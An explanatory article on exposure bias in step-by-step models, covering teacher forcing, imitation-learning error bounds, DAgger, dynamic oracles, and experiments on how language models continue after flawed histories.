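# Exposure bias in multi-step systems, and whether training on synthetic mistakes helps them recover

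## What is exposure bias, and what counts as recovering from a mistake?

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a step-by-step system learns and how it runs. During training, each step builds on correct earlier steps, but in use it builds on the system's own earlier output, including any mistakes. The system therefore ends up in situations its training didn't cover, where it may do worse. Researchers named the problem while working on programs that generate text, but it also affects driving software, robots, physics simulators and search tools.

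Most remedies include mistakes in training. Some come from the system's own attempts, while developers create others by adding noise to a correct example or writing a wrong step into it. These synthetic mistakes are usually easier to get, and the practical question is when they can replace real ones.

### One step at a time

A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to give every possible next token a probability. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

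From here on, the example is a model that has to add 4, 7, 5 and 6 in turn and write down the running total after each addition. The correct totals are 11, 16 and 22. The model's history is everything it has written or observed so far, so a correct history before the last addition is "11, 16". The history and the task (here, the four numbers) together make up the state in which the model chooses its next step. Gold steps are correct steps from a reference solution, and a gold history contains only gold steps. Training also needs an oracle, which is a source of correct next steps. A calculator would do for the sum. In other tasks, the oracle is a human expert, a solver program or a reference answer.

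During training, the model receives a state, and the training program checks how much probability the model gives to the correct next step. The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 if the model gave the correct step a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

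Now suppose the model's best guess for the first total is 12. Under teacher forcing, the training program penalises the guess, discards it and puts the correct total, 11, into the history before the model predicts the second total. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026) likewise defines teacher forcing as always giving the model the correct history rather than its own best guess from the previous step.

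Teacher forcing is popular because the correct target is always known and training is fast. In the example, 16 follows 11, and nobody has to work out what should follow 12. For ordinary text, the target is the next word of the document, so the data need no labels. Training is fast because the whole gold history exists before it starts. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can therefore work on all three totals at once, with each prediction based only on the totals before it. The same textbook's chapter *Transformers* (2025) explains that this is impossible in use, because the model has to finish one token before it can start on the next. Mihaylova and Martins (2019), in *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers*, add that teacher forcing tends to converge quickly. To train a transformer on its own predictions, they had to run the part that generates text twice,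 once to get the predictions and once to learn from them.

Gold histories also follow from the mathematics. The probability that the model produces the whole correct answer is a product:

p(11, 16, 22) = p(11) × p(16 | 11) × p(22 | 11, 16)

Here p(16 | 11) is the probability of writing 16 when the history is 11. Making the reference answer as likely as possible means raising these three factors, each of which is conditioned only on gold steps. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, concludes that generated histories do not belong in training as long as likelihood is the only goal. But the product contains no term for what the model does after writing 12, so the model could do anything there without changing its training score.

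### Two distributions of states

Exposure bias is the difference between two distributions: which states the model meets in training and how often, and which states it reaches in use and how often. In the addition example, the history before the second addition is always "11" in training. If the model writes 11 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1, then the history in use is "11" 90% of the time and "12" the other 10%.

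Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, express this as two averages of the same loss. Teacher forcing minimises the average over states that the oracle's steps lead to, but performance in use depends on the average over states the model reaches in its own rollouts, when it acts step by step on its own output. They also show that teacher forcing is equivalent to behaviour cloning, in which a machine learns to act by copying an expert in the states the expert visits. The theory of how such copying fails therefore also applies to text generation.

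A perfect model's rollouts would look exactly like the reference data and the two averages would agree, so the mismatch arises only because real models are imperfect. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) points out that the mismatch also comes from the choice of training histories rather than the model's structure. Changing the training might therefore fix it.

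In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in a search tool for questions whose answers are spread across two to four passages. The tool retrieves one passage at a time and adds each to its query before the next search. It was trained only on gold histories. On questions that need four passages, 19% of its histories held a wrong passage at the second step, 70% at the third and 89% at the fourth. The tool found a missing passage 67% of the time when its history was clean, but only 28% of the time when the history held a wrong passage.

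That gap overstates the damage from earlier mistakes, since the tool tends to make them on harder questions. When Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from a wider set of 1,358 contaminated states, the success rate rose from 20.8% to 32.1%. The mistakes in the history had lowered it by about 11 points, which is a lot, but most of the gap to 67% has to do with the difficulty of the questions.

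The term teacher forcing goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, although the technique was already common. The worry about leaving the correct path came from work on sequences of decisions. Daumé and colleagues (2009) proposed letting a model use its own predictions during training, and Ross and colleagues (2011) developed DAgger, a similar method for imitation learning. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, brought the concern to neural networks that write captions and parse sentences. They observed that an early mistake can take the model into states it never saw in training, and proposed scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own tokens into the history. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) then named the mismatch exposure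 bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

### Mistakes that spread without a mismatch

Error propagation is the spread of an early mistake to later steps. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, note that the literature often mentions it together with exposure bias, although the two concepts differ. They treat error propagation as a result of the mismatch between training and use, but it can also happen without one. Suppose the adding model is trained on its own rollouts until the states in training and in use coincide. If it still writes 12 once in ten tries and adds correctly from there, every later total in those runs will be off by one.

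Long runs can also fail by chance, even if the model doesn't get worse after a mistake. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) consider a model that gets 1% of tokens wrong. Over 200 tokens, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

Conversely, a mismatch may do little harm. A model that learned addition from gold histories may well add 5 to 12 as easily as to 11. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared how well language models continue real text and their own. The models did somewhat worse on their own text, but the drop was limited and did not seem to grow as the text went on.

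The two effects are hard to separate in an experiment. Wu and colleagues gave translation models the correct preceding words while they were translating. For English to Chinese, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 1.70 points in the first half of the sentence and 2.64 in the second. The larger gain in the second half is consistent with mistakes accumulating. But the correct words remove both the unfamiliar histories and the inherited mistakes, so we can't tell from the gain how much each contributed.

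Some failures have causes other than exposure bias. Bachmann and Nagarajan gave models a map in which several paths leave a central point, and asked them to write out the path that ends at a given goal. During training, teacher forcing reveals the first stop on the right path, and after that the model can mostly copy each next stop from the map. The models learned to copy but didn't learn which path to take. When a model picks the first stop, the state is the same in training and in use, so exposure bias can't explain the failure.

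### What recovery means

The model that wrote 12 can keep adding correctly from there and write 17 and 23. It can also return to the true totals, 16 and 22, or make new mistakes and write, for example, 18 and 25.

Recovery means returning to a correct course after a mistake, and it takes two forms. In the first, the model repairs the mistake and gets back to 16 and 22, either silently, by working out 4 + 7 + 5 afresh, or openly, by writing that 12 should have been 11. Repair is possible only because the state still includes the four numbers. A model that saw only the last total and the next number could not detect that 12 was wrong. In the second form, the model continues well despite the mistake, as in 17 and 23, where the error stays but doesn't grow.

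Which of the three continuations look good depends on how they are scored. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests language models on a long version of this task, in which the model looks up numbers in a list and keeps a running sum. Its step accuracy counts an update as correct if the model made the right change to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Its task accuracy counts a run as correct only if it contains no mistakes. The three continuations score as follows.

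| Totals written | Correct updates | Final total | Run free of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 17, 23 (continues well) | 2 of 3 | off by 1 | no |
| 12, 16, 22 (repairs) | 1 of 3 | correct | no |
| 12, 18, 25 (goes further astray) | 0 of 3 | off by 3 | no |

Step accuracy ranks the repaired run below the consistent one, because going from 12 to 16 is not a correct addition of 5. All three runs fail on task accuracy, so that measure gives no credit for any kind of recovery. The repair earns credit only when runs are scored on the final total.

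How useful it is to continue well after a mistake depends on the task. In a running sum, the error carries through to the end, so a user who wants the right answer needs it repaired. The search tool of Qiu and colleagues cannot remove a wrong passage from its query, but it can still find every missing passage, which gives the reader all the evidence. Continuing well is the only recovery possible in that tool, and it provides most of what users need.

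### What should the model learn to write next?

Suppose a trainer wants the model to practise on the history "12", where the first total should be 11. The trainer could keep the reference solution's second total, 16, as the target. This leads to the right final answer, but if the model attends only to the last total, it also teaches the model that 12 + 5 = 16. A target of 17 makes the arithmetic correct and keeps the earlier error. A written correction ("12 should be 11") would be clearest to a reader, but the reference solution doesn't include one, so someone has to write it.

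Keeping the target from the reference can go wrong with sentences. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a reference that reads "I took a long walk" and a model that has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the model would learn to write "walk" a second time. A proper oracle would give the best continuation of what the model has written, but Ranzato and colleagues say that computing such an oracle is generally intractable for text.

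A correct next step is easier to define in search. Qiu and colleagues train the model to retrieve the earliest gold passage missing from the history, however many wrong passages the history contains, and they never penalise it for ranking another missing gold passage higher. This is a dynamic oracle, which can supply a correct next step for states both on and off the gold path. Where such an oracle is impractical, developers can still train the model to continue from its own output. Scheduled sampling does this but keeps the reference's targets, which risks teaching the model to write "walk" a second time. Ranzato and colleagues instead score the finished text as a whole, so they don't need a correct next step for each state.

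### Three kinds of training history

A trainer can choose among three kinds of history. Gold histories, such as "11, 16", contain only correct steps. Synthetically corrupted histories are gold histories in which a rule, random noise or another model has inserted a mistake, for example by moving a total up or down by one. The third kind comes from the model's own rollouts and contains whatever mistakes the model made. Training on states that the current model reaches in its own rollouts is called on-policy training. If a history contains a wrong total, such as 12, the trainer can also use loss masking, which keeps the total in the history for later steps to build on but doesn't train the model to write it.

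Synthetic mistakes require no rollouts, and if a rule changed 11 to 12, the trainer knows exactly where the error is and what the correct value was. But they may not match the mistakes the model actually makes. Suppose the model tends to skip numbers, so that it adds 5 to 4 when it should have added 7, and writes 9 instead of 11. A rule that changes totals by one will never turn 11 into 9, so the model gets no practice on the histories it will meet in use. The model's own mistakes match better at first but go out of date, because once it stops skipping numbers, its old rollouts show errors it no longer makes.

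Qiu and colleagues trained the same search tool on each kind of history. They made the synthetic histories by inserting plausible but wrong passages into gold histories, with the same overall number of wrong passages as in the tool's own rollouts. Otherwise, a difference in results could simply come from the number of mistakes in the training histories.

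## How quickly do mistakes compound, and what does recovery buy?

The damage from a wrong step depends on how long the system stays off course afterwards. A driving program that drifts towards the kerb and steers back loses very little, but one that has never seen the kerb from that angle may keep drifting. Researchers who study behaviour cloning have used this difference to derive bounds on the total loss over a run, and the same bounds apply to teacher forcing.

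### The quadratic bound

A learner trained to copy an expert's demonstrations performs a task of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. In the states the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability e, averaged over the T steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the learner's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of T.

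The argument is short. Until its first mistake, the learner does what the expert would do, so it is still in a state that the expert visits. The chance that it makes its first mistake at a particular step is therefore at most its error rate at that step on the expert's states. Over the whole run, the chance of any mistake is at most T × e. After a mistake, the worst case is the full cost at every step, which adds at most T. Together:

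extra cost ≤ (chance of a mistake) × (cost of a mistake) ≤ Te × T = T²e

This version of the argument assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that e is the true error rate on the expert's states, which can be higher than the rate on the training examples. It holds in any environment, even one where every mistake is permanent.

If the cost is the number of steps spent off course, with e = 0.01 and T = 20, the bound is 4. A learner that is equally likely to make a mistake at every step and never recovers is off course at step t with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summed over the 20 steps, this gives about 2.0 expected steps off course. The total is about half the bound because mistakes are spread across the run, so on average each one affects only about half the steps. The cost reaches 4 when all the mistakes come at the start. A learner that errs with probability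 0.2 at the first step and never again still has an average error rate of 0.01, but it spends an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 steps off course.

Now let each mistake cost only the step on which it happens. The expected number of steps off course drops to 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. For something in between, suppose the learner has an even chance of getting back at each later step. If pₜ is the probability of being off course at step t, then

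pₜ₊₁ = ½pₜ + 0.01(1 − pₜ), with p₁ = 0.01

The term ½pₜ covers runs that stay off course, and the rest covers new mistakes. The sum over 20 steps is 0.37. Longer runs widen the gap:

| Steps in the run | Off course, no recovery | Off course, even chance of recovery per step | Off course, one step lost per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 7.2 | 0.77 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 37 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

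Even unreliable recovery greatly reduces the time a learner spends off course. Over 100 steps, a learner with a one-in-ten chance of recovering at each step spends 8.4 steps off course, compared with 37 for one that never recovers.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, recount an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model trained with teacher forcing predicts each output from the previous one. If its error rate on correct histories is e, the expected number of mistakes in use can be as high as

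T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4e) + ½

which is 1.86 for the same 20 steps. The formula fits a model with two possible outputs, where one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip makes them right again.

### What a way back is worth

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also prove a bound that grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. The extra cost is at most uTe, where e is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

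We can see why by starting with a run controlled entirely by the expert and giving the learner one more step at a time, from the first step onward. Each change affects the cost only if the learner and expert disagree at the added step. They disagree with probability e on average, and each disagreement adds at most u to the cost. After T changes, the learner controls the whole run, and the expected cost has risen by at most uTe.

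The bound depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. If the expert can get back within a few steps to the kind of state it would have been in anyway, u is a small constant. Suppose the expert has only a 50% chance of getting back at each later step. A mistake then adds just under two steps of error on average, and the bound for the 20-step run is about 0.4, close to the 0.37 above. If the expert cannot recover, as when the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

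The value of u also depends on the score. If the oracle in the running sum keeps adding from a wrong total, one mistake can make every step from then on count as wrong when the score counts correct totals, but only one step when it counts correct updates.

### DAgger

Behaviour cloning offers no control over the error rate in the learner's own states, because the training data don't include them. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects these states and has the expert label them. The algorithm of Ross and colleagues works as follows:

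1. Start with an empty dataset and any learner.
2. In round i, let a mixture of expert and learner act for T steps. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner does.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in every state the run visited, whoever was in control at the time.
4. Add these states and labels to the dataset, and keep everything from earlier rounds.
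5. Train a new learner on the whole dataset.
6. After the last round, return the learner that does best in validation.

Usually β₁ is 1, so the first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. After that, β can drop straight to 0 or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. The expert's label does not undo what the learner did. If the adding model writes 12, the run continues from 12, and the oracle has to supply the correct next step.

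The guarantee comes from online learning theory. Each round tests the latest learner, and DAgger then trains the learner that would have done best on all tests so far. With a suitable loss function, this strategy's average loss approaches that of the best single learner in hindsight. So after roughly uT rounds, at least one of the learners has an extra cost of at most uTe′ plus a constant, where e′ is the lowest average loss a single learner could achieve on all the collected states.

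The proof assumes unlimited runs per round and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. The error rate e′ can also be higher than behaviour cloning's e, since the same model has to handle more kinds of state. DAgger still does better in long runs unless the higher error rate cancels the gain from linear growth.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. A controller trained only to copy a human's driving didn't improve with more laps from the human, because the laps were much the same and didn't show how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell off after 5 rounds of one lap each, and it never fell off after 15 rounds.

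In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player often got stuck against one. DAgger's players got stuck in the same places, but they received the expert's labels there and learned to get out. The best setting halved the expert's share of control during data collection (β) every round, and its players covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long. Dropping β to 0 after the first round gave 2,980, possibly because the early learners got stuck and filled the dataset with views of the same obstacle.

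The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the model used its guess for one letter to help it read the next. It got 82% of letters right without using the previous letter, 83.6% when trained with teacher forcing and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. Most of the model's input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes can't change.

### Correct steps off the gold path

DAgger needs an expert who can label any state, and human experts are slow and expensive. For some tasks, a program can work out the label from the reference answer. *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2012) did this for parsers that find a sentence's grammatical structure by linking each word to the word it depends on. In "He wrote her a letter," both "her" and "letter" depend on "wrote". The parser reads from left to right and keeps unfinished words on a stack.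 At each step it can link the top word of the stack to the next unread word in either direction, remove the top word, or move the next word onto the stack.

Earlier training methods used a static oracle, which turns the reference structure into one fixed sequence of moves and is reliable only along that sequence. Suppose the parser puts "her" on the stack without linking it to "wrote". It can no longer make that link, and "her" now sits between "wrote" and the rest of the sentence. If the parser then follows the static oracle, it also misses the links from "wrote" to "letter" and to the full stop, for a total of three missing links. It would do better to attach "her" to "letter". That link is wrong, but it takes "her" off the stack, so the parser can still make the other two links and misses only one.

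Goldberg and Nivre define the loss of a structure as the number of reference links it lacks, and the cost of a move as the damage it adds:

cost of a move = lowest loss still reachable after it − lowest loss reachable before it

Their dynamic oracle accepts every move that rules out no further reference links, and every state has at least one such move. It accepts attaching "her" to "letter" because the parser had already lost the correct link. The oracle is fast because a program only has to count the reference links that each move rules out. Ordinary sentences have no such simple count, which is why Ranzato and colleagues considered a proper oracle for text intractable.

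Goldberg and Nivre's parser followed only correct moves for its first two passes through the data. From the third pass, it followed its own prediction 90% of the time, right or wrong, and learned from the moves a dynamic oracle identified as best in whatever state it reached. They describe this as an approximation of DAgger. On Wall Street Journal text, the share of words with the right link and label rose from 87.69% to 88.72%. A parser trained with the same oracle but without making mistakes reached only 87.83%, so most of the gain came from practice after mistakes. Across ten languages, the average gain was 1.5 points, though Hungarian and Turkish hardly changed. The parser can't delete a link, so it learned to choose well after a mistake but not to undo it.

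### When copying is enough

Behaviour cloning often works better than the quadratic bound suggests, partly because of where the errors come from. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three regimes, assuming unlimited demonstrations. In the easy regime, the learner's model is flexible enough to represent the expert exactly, so more data brings both e and T²e down to zero.

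In the hard regime, the model cannot represent the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. The demonstrations don't show how to recover from those states, so in the worst case the extra cost grows quadratically with the length of the run unless the learner can query the expert again. In the middle regime, called Goldilocks, the model is also imperfect, but the learner reaches only states that the expert sometimes visits. If the learner visits each state at most C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost is at most the smaller of CuTe and T²e. For a 100-step run with e = 0.01, u = 2 and C = 5, the bound falls from 100 to 10.

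The same paper describes how a low error rate can hide a serious problem. A driving program that sees its own previous action learns that braking nearly always follows braking. This rule predicts the demonstrations well, but once the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. The paper's remedy for the Goldilocks regime, ALICE, uses a simulator to find which states the learner reaches, then gives more weight to demonstrations from those states. If the weights are accurate, the factor C disappears without new labels. But the standard benchmarks left little room for improvement, because plain behaviour cloning came close to the expert on most of them with only 25 demonstrations. On Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, it scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496.

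Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, examine the easy regime with a limited number of demonstrations, n. Earlier theory gave an extra cost proportional to T²/n when every step has its own cost. They prove that T/n is possible without any interaction. Their result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, and a model that can represent it. The model must also use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, and train on the logarithmic loss that is standard for language models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

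extra cost ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the highest possible cost of a whole run and |Π| is the number of decision rules the learner chooses from. The length of the run matters only through R. If a run simply passes or fails, R is 1 and the length drops out.

The quadratic bound holds but can be loose, because it limits the chance that a run contains a mistake to T × e, a figure reached only if no run contains more than one. Suppose instead that the learner misunderstands the starting situation in 1% of runs and errs at all 20 steps of those runs. Then e is still 0.01, but only 1% of runs contain a mistake, so the expected cost is at most 0.2 steps, compared with the quadratic bound of 4. Foster and colleagues bound the share of runs with a mistake directly. This share is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because the two follow the same path until they first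 disagree.

Foster and colleagues also prove that under these conditions no method can beat T/n on every problem, even if it can question the expert during training and each mistake does only one step's worth of damage. DAgger therefore has no general advantage in long runs here. It can have one if each step has its own parameters, because behaviour cloning's error then grows with T² again. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² for every method, interactive or not.

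Recovery can also help in a run of just two steps. Foster and colleagues construct a task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but a mistake is easy to correct. Behaviour cloning has to learn the hard action from many demonstrations, while DAgger can get that action wrong and learn the correction instead.

In their experiments, the gap between the learner and the expert did not grow with longer runs on Walker2d or the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a task where the learner had to close brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex expert. In all these tests, they gave the learner the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert.

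Outside such tests, a model can rarely represent its expert exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that training with any objective in the style of next-token prediction can fall short of the best model in the learner's class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the sequence length. The same data would allow a constant factor, so the gap comes from the step-by-step objective. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) are consistent with this. In tasks where observations reveal only part of the state, the performance lost with behaviour cloning depended strongly on the length of the run, and that lost with DAgger less so. The paper tentatively attributes this more to the model's inability to represent the expert than to a shortage of data.

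The expert's labels may also contain errors. For this case, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues for on-policy distillation, where a student model learns from an expert's feedback on the student's own runs. But it also gives an example in which noisy labels make the student's small errors hard to detect. If the student errs with a small probability e at each step, it drifts from the expert by an amount proportional to Te over a run of T steps, but the difference detectable from the noisy labels is proportional only to Te². A student can therefore look almost perfect at each step and still be noticeably worse than the expert over a long run.

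### Continuous actions

All these bounds count mistakes, which doesn't work for continuous actions such as a steering angle. A learner never matches the expert's angle exactly, so its error rate e is 1 and the bound T²e is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's. They prove that the loss from these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

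Mistakes can compound exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance fades by itself. One theorem shows this for learners that can't experiment with the system and whose actions vary smoothly with the state, apart from noise that is the same everywhere. However such a learner uses the demonstrations, its worst-case error when run for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 2.7 after 20 steps and about 130 after 100.

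A simplified one-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Here x is a small deviation from the expert's path, and a is the learner's correction. After one step, the deviation becomes either ρx + a or −ρx + a, where ρ is slightly more than 1. The demonstrations never leave the path, so the learner can't tell from them which system it is in. A smooth correction is roughly proportional to a small deviation, so a = kx for some k. Each step then multiplies the deviation by k + ρ in the first system or k − ρ in the second. For any k, at least one of these factors is larger than 1 in size, so the deviation grows in that system. For example, k = −ρ removes the deviation in one step in the first system but more than doubles its size at every step in the second.

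In this example the deviation would grow even if the learner did nothing. The systems in the theorem, by contrast, are stable, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would not imitate the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of these stable systems, random actions did better than all the learned policies. During training, behaviour cloning came to perform worse in use while its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

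Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. This is compatible with the theorem, which shows that bad systems exist but not how common they are. The result is worse for unstable systems, where, with enough dimensions, the error can grow like 2ᵀ for every learner that has only the demonstrations.

In stable systems, action chunking can help. Robot developers often use this method, in which the robot plans several actions at once and carries them out without looking again. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, it avoided the exponential growth in errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves a more modest result for a setting where errors can otherwise grow like 2ᵀ over T steps. With chunks of k actions, the growth is at most of order (k + 1) to the power T/k, if the learner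 fits the expert well over whole chunks. For 20 steps and chunks of four, that is about 3,000 instead of a million. A policy that chooses each action from an older state achieves the same reduction, so the benefit doesn't depend on making fewer decisions.

Better demonstrations can also solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread widely enough and the expert steers back after disturbances, plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error, even in a system that would be unstable without the expert. Its loss when deployed is then at most proportional to T times its error on the demonstrations, plus a term for states at the edge of the data. Noise in the expert's actions can provide this spread by pushing the expert off its usual path and making it demonstrate the way back.

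## Do language models go wrong after a flawed beginning?

The bounds on compounding error describe worst cases, and language models may do much better in practice. Researchers test this by giving a model a flawed history and checking how it continues. In some experiments they plant the flaw themselves, for example by shuffling words or writing a wrong step. In others the model writes the history, including any mistakes. Planting an error lets researchers isolate its effect by comparing the same history with and without it. The model's own mistakes are the ones that matter in use, but they tend to occur in hard cases, where the model might have failed anyway.

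From 2018 to 2022, most experiments tested models that continued a text or translated a sentence, and the results conflicted. Since 2025, researchers have turned to models that reason or act over many steps.

### Swapping the beginning

In 2019, He and colleagues trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles with teacher forcing and had it continue four kinds of beginning: real text, text the model had written itself, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors accumulated, the model should have done visibly worse after its own text than after real text, but they saw no noticeable difference. The model showed what they called self-recovery: it wrote fairly good text even after shuffled words, and its output after random words still had some basic structure.

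They divided the model's score after real text by its score after its own text, so a ratio of 1 means that its own text did no harm. They scored the next 20 words by their overlap with real passages (BLEU) and by other automatic measures of quality and diversity. The ratio stayed at about 1.01 or below for beginnings of 20 to 60 words. Deliberately damaging the beginning lowered the scores more. Shuffling its words gave a BLEU ratio of 1.06 for beginnings of 20 words and 1.10 for 60, and replacing 30% of the words with random ones lowered the score by around 10%. The harm from shuffling faded if the model wrote more text before the scoring began.

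These scores ignore whether a continuation fits its beginning. He et al. therefore also measured the distance between the model's next-word probabilities and the true ones, and divided the average distance after the model's own text by the average after real text. In their toy example, texts are two letters long, and each letter is A or B with equal probability. The model starts with A 90% of the time. After an A, it writes another A with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, but after a B its probabilities are correct. Its distance from the truth is therefore 0.4 after A and 0 after B. Real texts start with A half the time, so the average distance after real beginnings is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. After the model's own beginnings it is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which gives a ratio of 1.8.

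Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so He and colleagues used one language model as a stand-in for the source of human text and trained a smaller model on its output. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.03 and did not rise with length, compared with almost 1.9 for shuffled text. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a model like the toy model, because a model learns most about the beginnings that are common in its data, which are also the ones it should write most often.

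Human raters gave similar results. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of the text at 3.61 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's own. They rated how well the continuation fitted what came before at 3.93 and 3.80, respectively. The final version of the paper, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), kept the conclusion that the harm is limited and suggested that self-recovery counteracts exposure bias.

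Open-ended text is an easy test, though, because a model can leave a garbled passage behind and start a new sentence. In a running sum, a wrong total affects every later total until the model corrects it. He et al. also note that a model would pass their test if it ignored its history entirely.

Models can also recover in stricter tasks if the history contains enough redundant information. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers. The rule can still be inferred from the numbers left intact. With 40% of the numbers corrupted, a model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time, although it had never seen a corrupted sequence in training.

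### Counting the accumulated error

Arora and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion in 2022. They used the imitation-learning view of text generation, in which an oracle supplies the correct probabilities for the next token. The loss at each step is the average logarithm of the oracle's probability for a token divided by the model's. If e is the average loss per step on the oracle's histories, a text of l tokens should have a total loss of l × e when mistakes don't accumulate. Their measure is the percentage by which the loss on the model's own histories exceeds this:

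excess error = (total loss on own histories − l × e) / (l × e) × 100%

For example, if e is 0.1 and the text has 100 tokens, the expected total is 10. If the total on the model's own histories is 14, the excess is 40%.

They tested the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. The oracle was a GPT-2 model with extra training on Wikipedia text. Starting from 20,000 real beginnings of 50 tokens, the model wrote until the text ended or reached 512 tokens. The excess depended heavily on how the software picked tokens:

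| Way of choosing tokens | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the five most probable texts so far) | 70% |
| Greedy (always takes the most probable token) | 61% |
| Random sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% |

The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so the total loss grew faster than length. Arora and colleagues describe this growth as near-quadratic, in line with the theory. But even with beam search, the total loss was only 1.7 times what it would be without accumulation, far below the quadratic bound of 500 times for 500 tokens.

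They also found that perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, doesn't capture this accumulation. Perplexity is based on the probability a model gives each token of a real text, so it measures performance only on gold histories. Its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the average loss on the oracle's histories, but at only 0.40 with the average loss on the model's own.

Both teams tested the model's own mistakes and compared its next-token probabilities on two kinds of history, so a ratio of 1.03 (a 3% excess) and an excess of 39% measure much the same thing. Part of the disagreement comes from length. If the excess under random sampling had grown in proportion to length, 39% at 512 tokens would mean less than 5% at 60 tokens, which is not far from what He and colleagues measured. But they saw no upward trend, even with beginnings of 100 words.

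The choice of distance also matters because the logarithm in Arora's measure has no upper limit, unlike the distances He and colleagues used. A few histories where the model gives almost no probability to a token the oracle expects can raise the average a lot. Arora's oracle is another weak point. It stood in for human writers, whereas the larger model in He and colleagues' experiment defined what was correct. Arora's oracle had learned from normal text, so its probabilities after a strange passage may be a poor guide to what should follow. Its extra training on Wikipedia also gave it knowledge that the tested model lacked.

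Finally, He and colleagues sampled at random, while the largest excesses in Arora's results came from greedy decoding and beam search, which often make a model repeat itself. The evidence for serious harm is therefore weak for short texts sampled at random, but stronger for long texts generated by searching for the most probable continuation.

### Decline, loops and hallucination

Text can also get worse towards the end for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. When a sentence is translated into English, German or Chinese, the first half is usually better than the second, which many researchers had attributed to error propagation. Wu and colleagues tested this in 2018 by training models to write translations from right to left. If early mistakes caused the decline, the left half should now have been worse, because the model wrote it last. For English to German, the left half still scored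 7.11 BLEU against 6.45 for the right half. In translations into Japanese, the right half was better whichever direction the model wrote in.

The difference remained when Wu and colleagues supplied the correct preceding words, so error propagation accounts for only part of the decline. They attribute the rest to grammar. English tends to put the main subject first and add details later, whereas Japanese tends to do the reverse. English sentence openings are also more predictable.

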